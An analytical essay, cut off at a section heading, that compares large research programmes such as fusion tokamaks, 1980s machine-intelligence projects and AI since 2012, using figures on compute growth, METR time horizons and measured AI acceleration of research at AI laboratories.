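The values in the table come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), with the triple product shown as a multiple of the first entry. Hsu works for an investor in fusion companies, but the experimental results come from peer-reviewed publications.

| Tokamak | Year | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Temperature (million °C) | Confinement (seconds) | Triple product |
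|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Alcator C, US | 1984 | 150 | 17 | 0.052 | 6,000 |
| TFTR, US | 1995 | 6.6 | 500 | 0.28 | 40,000 |
| JET, Britain | 2021 | 8.5 | 130 | 0.23 | 11,000 |
| SPARC, US (projected) | 2027 | 40 | 230 | 0.77 | 310,000 |
| ITER, France (projected) | 2039 | 10 | 230 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

Between 1969 and 1995, the triple product achieved in fusion tokamaks (plasma density times temperature times confinement time) doubled about every 1.7 years, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Nearly all the gain from T-3 in 1969 to TFTR in 1995 came from higher temperatures and longer confinement, since TFTR's plasma was only about three times as dense. No later tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's data has exceeded TFTR's triple product. If ITER meets its target in 2039, the triple product will have doubled about every 14 years since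 1995.

The flat record for the triple product makes progress look more stalled than it was. Density and confinement time can substitute for each other, but temperature cannot substitute for either, and TFTR's record owes a lot to a temperature well above the useful range. In 1997, JET produced about two thirds as much fusion energy as the heat put in, a higher ratio than TFTR's, despite a lower triple product. JET's 2021 and 2023 experiments aimed at longer runs to prepare for ITER. They set records for total fusion energy of 59 and then 69 megajoules, though 69 megajoules is only about 19 kilowatt-hours.

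Progress also comes in large steps because a plasma holds its heat longer in a bigger machine or a stronger magnetic field. TFTR, JET and their Japanese rival JT-60 all started up between 1982 and 1985. Better use of these machines could not replace the next step, ITER, which governments first discussed in 1985 and agreed to build in 2006.

### Did fusion lack money?

Supporters of fusion often reply that governments never funded it adequately. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with several levels of effort. The most ambitious was meant to lead to a demonstration power plant by about 1990, while the lowest might never have produced one. American funding in the following decades fell far short of what the ambitious versions required.

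The reply is partly persuasive. The government approved the record-setting TFTR in the 1970s, when budgets were growing, and progress stalled after years of smaller budgets. But the plan's dates were forecasts by people whose programme would have received the money. The first cost estimates for the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project were far too low, even though the basic method already existed in both cases.

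The 1976 planners also could not have known how plasmas would behave in larger machines. In 1982 physicists in Germany found by accident that, under certain conditions, a plasma suddenly holds its heat about twice as long. ITER's design relies on this effect. More money might have brought the discovery forward by paying for more experiments, but nobody could have scheduled it.

ITER is a partial test of what money can do. Its members have spent many billions of euros on it, and its main fusion experiments have still slipped to 2039. Some of the delay comes from dividing the manufacturing among seven members, and that part provides little evidence about the physics. Underfunding therefore explains part of fusion's lateness, but the 1976 plan is weak evidence that full funding would have produced a power plant by 1990. A plant also needs a way to make its own tritium and walls that survive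 years of neutron bombardment. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) caution in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that plasma conditions are only one of many factors that decide whether a design can become a commercial plant.

The National Ignition Facility in California instead fires 192 lasers into a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush a pellet of fuel. The pellet fuses before it flies apart. On 5 December 2022 the fuel released 1.5 times as much energy as the lasers delivered. No controlled fusion experiment had previously produced more energy than it received. An experiment in April 2025 released 4.13 times as much as the lasers delivered. However, the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver about 2, so even that experiment released only about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew.

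Private companies had raised about $10 billion for fusion by 2025. In Wurzel and Hsu's figures, the best triple product from Tokamak Energy's ST40 is less than a hundredth of TFTR's, and Zap Energy's is less than a six-hundredth. Both machines are far smaller and cheaper than TFTR, so the companies could still succeed, but investors are relying on gains that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC is the most conventional of the private machines. It should nearly match ITER's triple product with a much smaller plasma, because its magnets are about twice as strong. They use a family of superconductors that was discovered in 1986, but manufacturers could not supply sufficient lengths until much later. No budget could have bought those magnets in 1976, though enough money could have paid for a bigger machine with weaker ones. As of 2026, the performance of both SPARC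 and ITER is still a projection.

### Machine intelligence in the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost ¥54 billion (about $417 million), according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It employed about 100 young engineers. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes the goal in *Aim of the Project* as a new kind of computer that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. Its programs would consist of facts and rules. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chika's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine would infer that Aiko is Chika's grandparent. The engineers wanted it to make at least 100 million such inferences a second, about a thousand times as many as an ordinary workstation.

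The institute completed its prototype. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who assessed the results, praised the speed the engineers had gained by running many processors in parallel. Yet his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". He thought economic impact was the wrong test for basic research and expected large benefits later. Nakamura and Shibuya's *Japan's technology policy* (1996) also argues that commercial success was never the goal. They are right that the project should not be judged by its early sales, but the large benefits Bibel expected have not come. Programmers still use logic programming for specialised tasks, while most commercial AI relies on neural networks, which learn from examples.

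Fear of the Japanese project helped the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) win money for its Strategic Computing programme, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the programme's history. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993. The agency planned computers that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. The military was to get an assistant for pilots, software for managing naval battles and self-driving vehicles.

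DARPA planned for expert systems to do most of the reasoning. These were collections of if–then rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised 30,000 rules and 12,000 a second. The hardware arrived, but the expert systems did not scale up to use it. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years for 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, and faster chips would not shorten the interviews. The systems also failed on cases their rules did not cover.

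The eight-ton self-driving vehicle, which used a camera to follow roads, encountered many such cases. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud left by other vehicles confused it, and its performance changed with the position of the sun. After engineers added a mount that turned the camera on bends, the vehicle swerved until it left the road. Under pressure to stage successful demonstrations, the contractor concentrated on passing the next one and neglected more general abilities.

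Some of the money was well spent. The programme supported MOSIS, a service that turned researchers' chip designs into working chips within two months for a few hundred dollars and handled 1,880 projects in 1989. The programme also helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work. DART, a planning system, organised military transport in the 1991 Gulf War and reportedly saved more than the whole programme had cost. That estimate deserves some caution, since DARPA's director made an even larger claim for DART.

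### How much computation was missing

The systems that later succeeded used far more computation. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, won a major competition by a wide margin and led many researchers to adopt neural networks. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Strategic Computing had promised a machine that could do a billion operations a second by 1992. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 16 years, and training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would have taken nearly ten million years.

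Researchers in the 1980s had early versions of the right method. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University, which worked on DARPA's vehicles, trained a small neural network to steer a van from images about 30 pixels across. But *ARPA and SCI* cites the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that computers were then thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. Several details of the training method were also wrong. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which would have been hard to gather before digital cameras and the web.

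Computation was less scarce than these figures suggest. In 1993 the world's fastest computer came from Thinking Machines, a company that Strategic Computing had supported. At its full speed of about 60 billion operations a second, it could have trained AlexNet in about three months. But researchers need many failed attempts to get such a system right, and this machine, costing tens of millions of dollars, would have allowed only four attempts a year.

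### Can money buy the prerequisites?

*ARPA and SCI* concludes that the programme failed more because the technology was not ready than because of managers or politics. On this view, an agency such as DARPA is too small to create the prerequisites for a technology, so it should look for technologies that are already maturing and help them along. Near-simultaneous successes support the argument. For example, Celera and the public genome project reached the same sequencing speed within months of each other, once both had the new machines.

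While a prerequisite is missing, extra effort produces little progress. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance stays very high until the prerequisite arrives, then drops. HIV vaccine research may still lack such a prerequisite.

If the prerequisite is steadily getting cheaper, however, a larger budget can shorten the wait. Suppose a project needs a certain amount of computation, and the price of computation halves every two years. A tenfold fall in price takes 3.3 halvings, so a tenfold budget lets the project start about 6.6 years earlier. A hundredfold budget brings the start forward by about 13 years. Nobody can do a similar calculation for cancer, where the missing prerequisite was an understanding of the disease.

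Programmes can also create prerequisites, sometimes for goals other than their own. Strategic Computing's work on parallel processing did little for expert systems, but neural networks later depended on parallel hardware. If every funder had waited for the right moment, some of these prerequisites would have come later.

Recognising the right moment in advance is harder. Afterwards, anyone can blame a failure on a missing prerequisite or credit a success to having everything in place, and neither explanation can be proved wrong. DARPA's planners had thought carefully about prerequisites. They drew their programme as a pyramid, with chip manufacturing at the bottom, then computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top, and they meant to develop every layer together. Roland and Shiman write that these technologies "seemed ripe in the early 1980s". The planners expected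 a lack of computing power to be the obstacle for expert systems. They largely solved that problem, but then found that the rules themselves did not scale.

Some people have correctly judged in advance how much a method had to improve. The National Research Council advised in 1988 that the genome project should improve its sequencing methods before starting large-scale work. Engineers working on extreme ultraviolet lithography knew how much brighter their light source had to become. In both cases the basic method already worked, so people could measure the remaining gap. In 1983 DARPA could measure the speed of its computers, but it had no way to measure how far it was from using a list of rules to interpret a road.

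## AI since 2012 as a case of heavy investment

The computation that DARPA's planners lacked in the 1980s had become affordable by 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition competition. Companies have since increased the computation, staff and funding behind AI simultaneously, and the systems have gone from labelling photographs to finishing programming tasks that take people days. Larger computers account for much of this progress and better methods for most of the rest, but estimates of how quickly the methods improved range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

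### Computation, staff and money

Training Grok 3, a language model released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). That is 800 million times as many as AlexNet needed a little over twelve years earlier, or a 5.2-fold increase each year. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study, also puts the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that pace, computation doubles every five months, whereas the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years.

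Most of this growth came from higher spending. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year. Total growth was a factor of 5 a year, so the remaining factor of 3.8 came from buying more chips or running them for longer. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation supplied about a sixth of the growth. The true share is somewhat larger because developers have also switched to less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chip do more operations.

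Staff numbers grew more slowly. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold figure for the leading laboratories combined. At that rate, staff double about every ten months, while research effort on chips took about ten years to double. These head counts include non-research staff, such as salespeople, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

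Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon had $410 billion in capital spending in 2025 and plan about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). These amounts are about 1.3% and 2.3% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, which Berg and Ho convert to about $122 billion in today's economy.

Only part of this capital spending goes to developing AI. The total also includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres abroad, and many of the AI chips are used to answer customers' questions rather than to run experiments. But the Manhattan Project also spent most of its budget on construction, and only about 9% on research. If 17% of the 2026 total went to developing AI, that spending would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

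AI companies also earn money from the technology while they develop it. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. The bomb and the moon landings earned nothing, so their funding depended on governments' willingness to keep paying.

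### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run such a project could do. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' AI chips and spend up to 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year. NASA received the same share of GDP at the peak of Apollo, and about half of that was for Apollo itself.

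Three years of this spending, with 80% of it on hardware, would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second calculation, based on projected sales by the chipmaker Nvidia, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, 500 times the computation used to train Grok 3. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought a determined government could supply it.

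A national project would save only one to two years. Without it, the largest training runs would reach the same size around the end of 2028 if they kept growing fivefold a year, or in the summer of 2029 if they grew fourfold a year, the rate in an earlier Epoch study. Much of the time saved would come from pooling, since Berg and Ho estimate that combining the country's chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computation, about a year's normal growth.

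Private spending has since overtaken the scenario's $244 billion. The four companies plan to spend about three times that amount in 2026, although the money is divided among rivals and partly goes to other uses. Berg and Ho also point to a serial bottleneck. Before a much larger training run, developers do experiments and trial runs to reduce the risk of failure, and these take time whatever the budget.

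### Capability scores and time horizons

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress in the best released models had sped up once and then kept a steady pace.

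The speed-up may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results.

A point on the index also has no natural meaning. An essay on benchmarks, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that scores can show which of two models is better but not how much better, so a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, and a large rise a small gain. If that is right, a steady 14 points a year cannot prove that progress itself was steady.

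METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. Its researchers have each model attempt a set of timed tasks, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. Tadepalli reports METR's estimates that this horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

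The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is also a tenfold increase per year.

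Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so the horizon probably overstates progress in those years relative to later ones.

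Long horizons are also expensive to measure. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

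METR's November update added longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from daily work at the laboratories are also less impressive than benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their systems complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives values 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

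Part of this gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI systems, and they may choose harder ones as the systems improve, so success rates at work can rise more slowly than ability. Even so, Naam's figures are good evidence that an AI system with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks cannot necessarily replace a researcher for a week.

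### Does a flat test score mean diminishing returns?

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. When it appeared in 2020, GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023. GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science, followed in late 2023, and the best model at its launch scored 39%. By 2025 the top score was 93%, above the expert baseline of 81.2%, as R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports. Within a few years, each test went from difficult for the best models to nearly useless for comparing them.

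In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research has sharply diminishing returns. Yearly gains in MMLU scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on AI research, by his figures, rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion.

The gains are shrinking mostly because the test has a ceiling. A model that already scores 89% cannot gain 16 points. The share of mistakes removed is a more informative measure. A rise from 44% to 60% removes about 29% of a model's mistakes, and a rise from 89% to 92.6% removes about 33%, so the later gain is slightly larger by that measure. Some of the official answers are also wrong, so a model would have to repeat those errors to get a perfect score.

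Another weakness is that his spending figures may not measure research, because they come from PitchBook and CB Insights, which mainly track investment in companies. Someone who measured progress with GPQA for the two years after its launch would see very large gains while spending rose.

El Louadi's claim that progress relied on rapidly growing inputs is better supported. Training computation grew about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, or only 3.3 times a year, and it grew more slowly before that. Progress that relies on growing inputs can coexist with high returns to research, as it did in chips, where each doubling took more effort than the last.

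Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that is harder to saturate. A language model's early training, called pretraining, consists mostly of predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he tracks the error in these predictions on text held back from training. The error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. These errors are in natural logarithms, so the probability the models typically gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

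Anyone who tracked only the error in predicting held-back text would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The gains in those years came mostly from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other changes made after the model has learned to predict text. The error began to fall quickly again in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the text sample is small.

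### How fast the methods improved

Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, getting the same performance from less computation, by finding better network designs, cleaner training data or better training procedures. The leading laboratories keep most of these improvements secret, so outsiders have to infer them from the models.

Researchers can measure gains in training efficiency by comparing how much computation went into training language models from different years and how well each model predicts text. They then fit an equation in which a model's performance depends on both its computation and its date. If a model from 2022 matches one from 2021 with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled in a year. Researchers using this method estimate that efficiency has grown about threefold a year.

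Another way to measure progress is by the cost of running a model. For this, Tadepalli relies mainly on a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the prices of models that anyone can download and run. They found that, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the computation needed for a fixed GPQA score fell by 1.17 log points a year, or about 3.2-fold. Tadepalli warns that the study covers few models and a short period.

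The estimates of up to 60-fold a year start with the first model to reach a given score on a broad set of benchmarks. Researchers then find the later model that reached the same score with the least training computation. This gives much higher figures for several reasons:

- Benchmark scores include gains from post-training, which pretraining error does not capture.
- Developers may train small models on questions that resemble the benchmarks.
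- A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, a technique known as distillation.

Distillation can have a large effect on measured efficiency. Suppose a model took 100 units of computation to train. A developer then uses 1,000 units to train a bigger model, and trains a small model on the bigger one's answers. The small model matches the first model's score after only 5 units of training. That is a 20-fold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the bigger model's training, which brings the total to about ten times what the first model took. The 20-fold figure therefore applies only to developers who already have the bigger model.

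The highest estimates therefore best describe how fast developers can reproduce existing abilities with less computation. An estimate near threefold is closer to what a leading laboratory gains from better methods when it trains a more capable model, though it is probably too low because it leaves out most post-training. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that some algorithms may only become useful at larger scales, in which case efficiency would improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

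If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, computation accounts for 59% of their combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency instead grows 60-fold, computation accounts for only 28%. Whitfill and colleagues, whose estimate Tadepalli uses, attribute 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to better algorithms and 54% to computation, which is closer to the share implied by the threefold estimate.

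The horizon has grown about 6.9-fold a year since 2023, according to the figures Tadepalli uses. If algorithms accounted for 46% of that growth, again on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would have grown only about 2.4-fold a year without any increase in training computation, doubling every nine months instead of every four. Even this estimate may overstate the role of ingenuity, because researchers used growing amounts of computation in the experiments that led to the better algorithms.

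### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of this research. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read the confidential version of the report and, from one of its indicators, calculated a speedup factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

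METR's review was part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate largely supersedes the August finding.

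OpenAI publishes its own measurements in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The table sets them beside the figures for Anthropic.

| Measured by | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall research speed, August 2026 | Less than twice as fast |
| Anthropic | Speed-up reported with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7-fold |
| METR, using Anthropic's data | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9-fold (1.5 to 2.8) |
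| METR | The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4-fold |
| Anthropic's staff, in informal polls | Their own productivity with AI | About 12-fold |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete alone | 13% in March, 35% in October |

The 12-fold figure is the weakest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated it as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers. The figure could also be compatible with a much smaller effect on the company as a whole. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long.

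A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller productivity gain. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth the same as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This too is only a rough estimate, because the choice was hypothetical and losing colleagues also means losing their judgement.

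Success rates and spending on agents show how much researchers use AI, but not whether research has become faster, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out about OpenAI's figures. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. In September, OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per researcher had also risen, but so had available computation, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

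METR's estimate measures the output of research directly, but it depends on the comparison period. Progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and the steady pace of Epoch's index both fit this explanation. METR suggests another, that Anthropic tunes its models less to public benchmarks than other developers do.

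The evidence also depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the released models alone fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including the newer unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

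METR estimates that AI caused roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Training computation may still have been growing as quickly as before, so buying more of it could account for a large part of the underlying progress.

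Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration in AI progress. Davidson thinks some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example because reinforcement learning opened up new gains. If so, what Bostrom calls recalcitrance fell, as it did when a new method replaced Sanger sequencing.

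OpenAI attributes less of its recent progress to AI than Anthropic does. It credits the steep fall in its models' prediction error in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. AI's contribution may differ between the two companies, or the difference may come from what they measured, since OpenAI's figure covers only pretraining and Anthropic's index covers finished models.

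## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares AI with the fourteen earlier cases. Its input figures mix budgets, research effort and computation, because no single measure exists for every case. The last three columns are therefore easier to compare across cases than the sizes of the input increases.

| Case | Growth of input | Growth of output | Period | Main mechanism | Main limit | Did progress outlast the funding? |
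|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Sequencing budget up 8-fold (1996–2002) | Finished share from 6% to nearly all (1998–2003) | 1990–2003 | Known method on an industrial scale | Mapping, repetitive DNA | Yes |
| DNA sequencing | Public money flat, private unknown | 920-fold cheaper | 2007–2011 | New method | Costs outside the machine, weak competition | Yes, more slowly |
| Manhattan Project | Almost nothing to 0.4% of GDP | Over 2,000-fold force per kilogram | 1941–1945 | New physics, several routes | Producing the material | Funding continued |
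| Apollo | Almost nothing to 0.4% of GDP | Moon landing | 1961–1969 | Trial and error | Testing large engines | No |
| Penicillin from mould | Not recorded | 300-fold more | 1943–1945 | Better moulds, deep tanks | Plant construction | Yes |
| Synthetic penicillin | About 1,000 chemists | No practical method | Wartime | None found | Unknown structure, fragile ring | Solved in 1957 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Up to $18 billion | First authorisation in 326 days | 2020 | Earlier research, overlapping trials | Waiting for infections | Unclear |
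| HIV vaccine | About $800 million a year | None licensed | Since 1983 | None found | The virus, slow trials | No vaccine yet |
| Solar modules | Research total unknown | 280-fold cheaper | 1976–2019 | Research, then larger factories | Costs outside the module | Yes |
| US weapons | Defence spending up nearly 30-fold | Labour per unit down 6.6% a month | 1940–1945 | Experience, outside advances | Varied by product | In some products |
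| Computer chips | Research up 18-fold | 3-million-fold more transistors | 1971–2014 | Repeated shrinking | Heat, light sources | Funding continued |
| War on cancer | Budget up 4-fold | Death rate down 29% since 1975 | 1971–2023 | Less smoking, screening | Unknown biology | Funding continued |
| Fusion | Rose, then fell | Triple product up 40,000-fold | 1969–1995 | Bigger machines | Size of the next machine | No |
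| 1980s machine intelligence | About $1.4 billion | Main goals missed | 1982–1993 | Hand-written rules | Rules did not scale | Through another method |
| AI since 2012 | Training computation up 5-fold a year | Task length up 7-fold a year since 2023 | 2012–2026 | Larger training runs, better methods | Time for experiments | Funding still growing |

Five generalisations fit many of these cases, but none of them fits all fifteen.

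### Known principles and quick tests

Heavy investment tends to work best when people already know the principle behind a solution. This was true of the atomic bomb, the moon rockets, the genome centres, the penicillin plants, chips, solar panels and wartime weapons. The COVID-19 vaccines and the new sequencing machines also drew on ideas that were many years old. Researchers on cancer, HIV and expert systems lacked such a principle, and large budgets achieved much less.

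Fusion is the clearest exception, since physicists understood the reaction by 1952 and still have no power plant. Synthetic penicillin is a partial exception, because chemists knew how to make many other drugs but did not know penicillin's structure.

Other exceptions are cases of rapid progress without a known principle. Engineers fixed the instability in the Saturn V's engines without a complete theory of it, and AI companies have advanced quickly even though researchers still disagree about the principles of intelligence. Both groups could run a trial, measure the result and try again. A quick, clear test may therefore matter more than a known principle. HIV researchers, by contrast, have to wait years for each result. Fusion physicists had good measurements, and the triple product rose quickly until the next trial required a machine that would take decades to build.

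### Parallel routes

Backing several routes guards against the failure of any one of them. The Manhattan Project could not have used its plutonium without implosion. Two of the six main vaccines in Operation Warp Speed never received American authorisation, yet the programme succeeded. Wartime governments still had penicillin when attempts to synthesise it failed, because factories were already growing it. Chipmakers kept using older lithography while extreme ultraviolet machines were delayed.

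Trying several routes gives less protection against failure when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle blocks all four routes, and that otherwise each has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 47%, compared with 94% without the shared obstacle, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 50%. HIV vaccines are probably an example, because the candidates all faced the same virus. AI companies may be in a similar position, because they mostly use closely related methods.

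A funder can also back many teams and miss the most successful one, as the National Human Genome Research Institute did in 2004 when it funded eighteen teams but not Solexa. Parallel routes are not essential, since Apollo succeeded with a single type of moon rocket. Solar panels and wartime weapons offer little evidence on whether parallel routes help, because manufacturers were improving products that already worked.

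### New methods and peak spending

DNA sequencing is the best evidence that the steepest gains come when a new method replaces an old one, regardless of spending. Sequencing costs fell fastest after 2007, when public spending on it was level or falling. Penicillin partly fits this pattern because deep tanks replaced shallow vessels, but companies were also building factories then.

The Manhattan Project combined a new method with a huge rise in spending, so its history can't show how much each contributed. The genome centres sped up in 1999 with better machines for the same chemistry and roughly twice the money. Other cases contradict the rule that faster progress comes from new methods. Solar module prices fell faster after 2001 largely because factories grew, while most modules still used silicon. American factories reduced the labour needed to make each weapon during a surge in orders,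 without replacing the basic designs. Chip density rose steadily through many changes of technique. In AI, neural networks displaced hand-written rules, but much of the progress since then has come from larger training runs.

This is the weakest of the five generalisations. A new method can make progress much faster, but so can expanding an old one that still has room to improve.

### Waits that money could not shorten

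Almost every programme had a step that more money could not speed up much. Vaccine trials had to wait for infections, the penicillin mould had to go through successive rounds of mutation, and lung cancer took decades to appear after people began smoking. New chip factories took time to start up, and large AI training runs needed trial runs first.

But some delays serve only to avoid wasting money, and a rich enough funder can skip them. The Manhattan Project skipped pilot plants, and the vaccine makers produced doses while trials were still running. The genome project could also have begun large-scale sequencing sooner, at a higher price.

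Solar panels and wartime weapons are the main exceptions, as their records show no single wait that set the pace.

### Exhausted methods and lost customers

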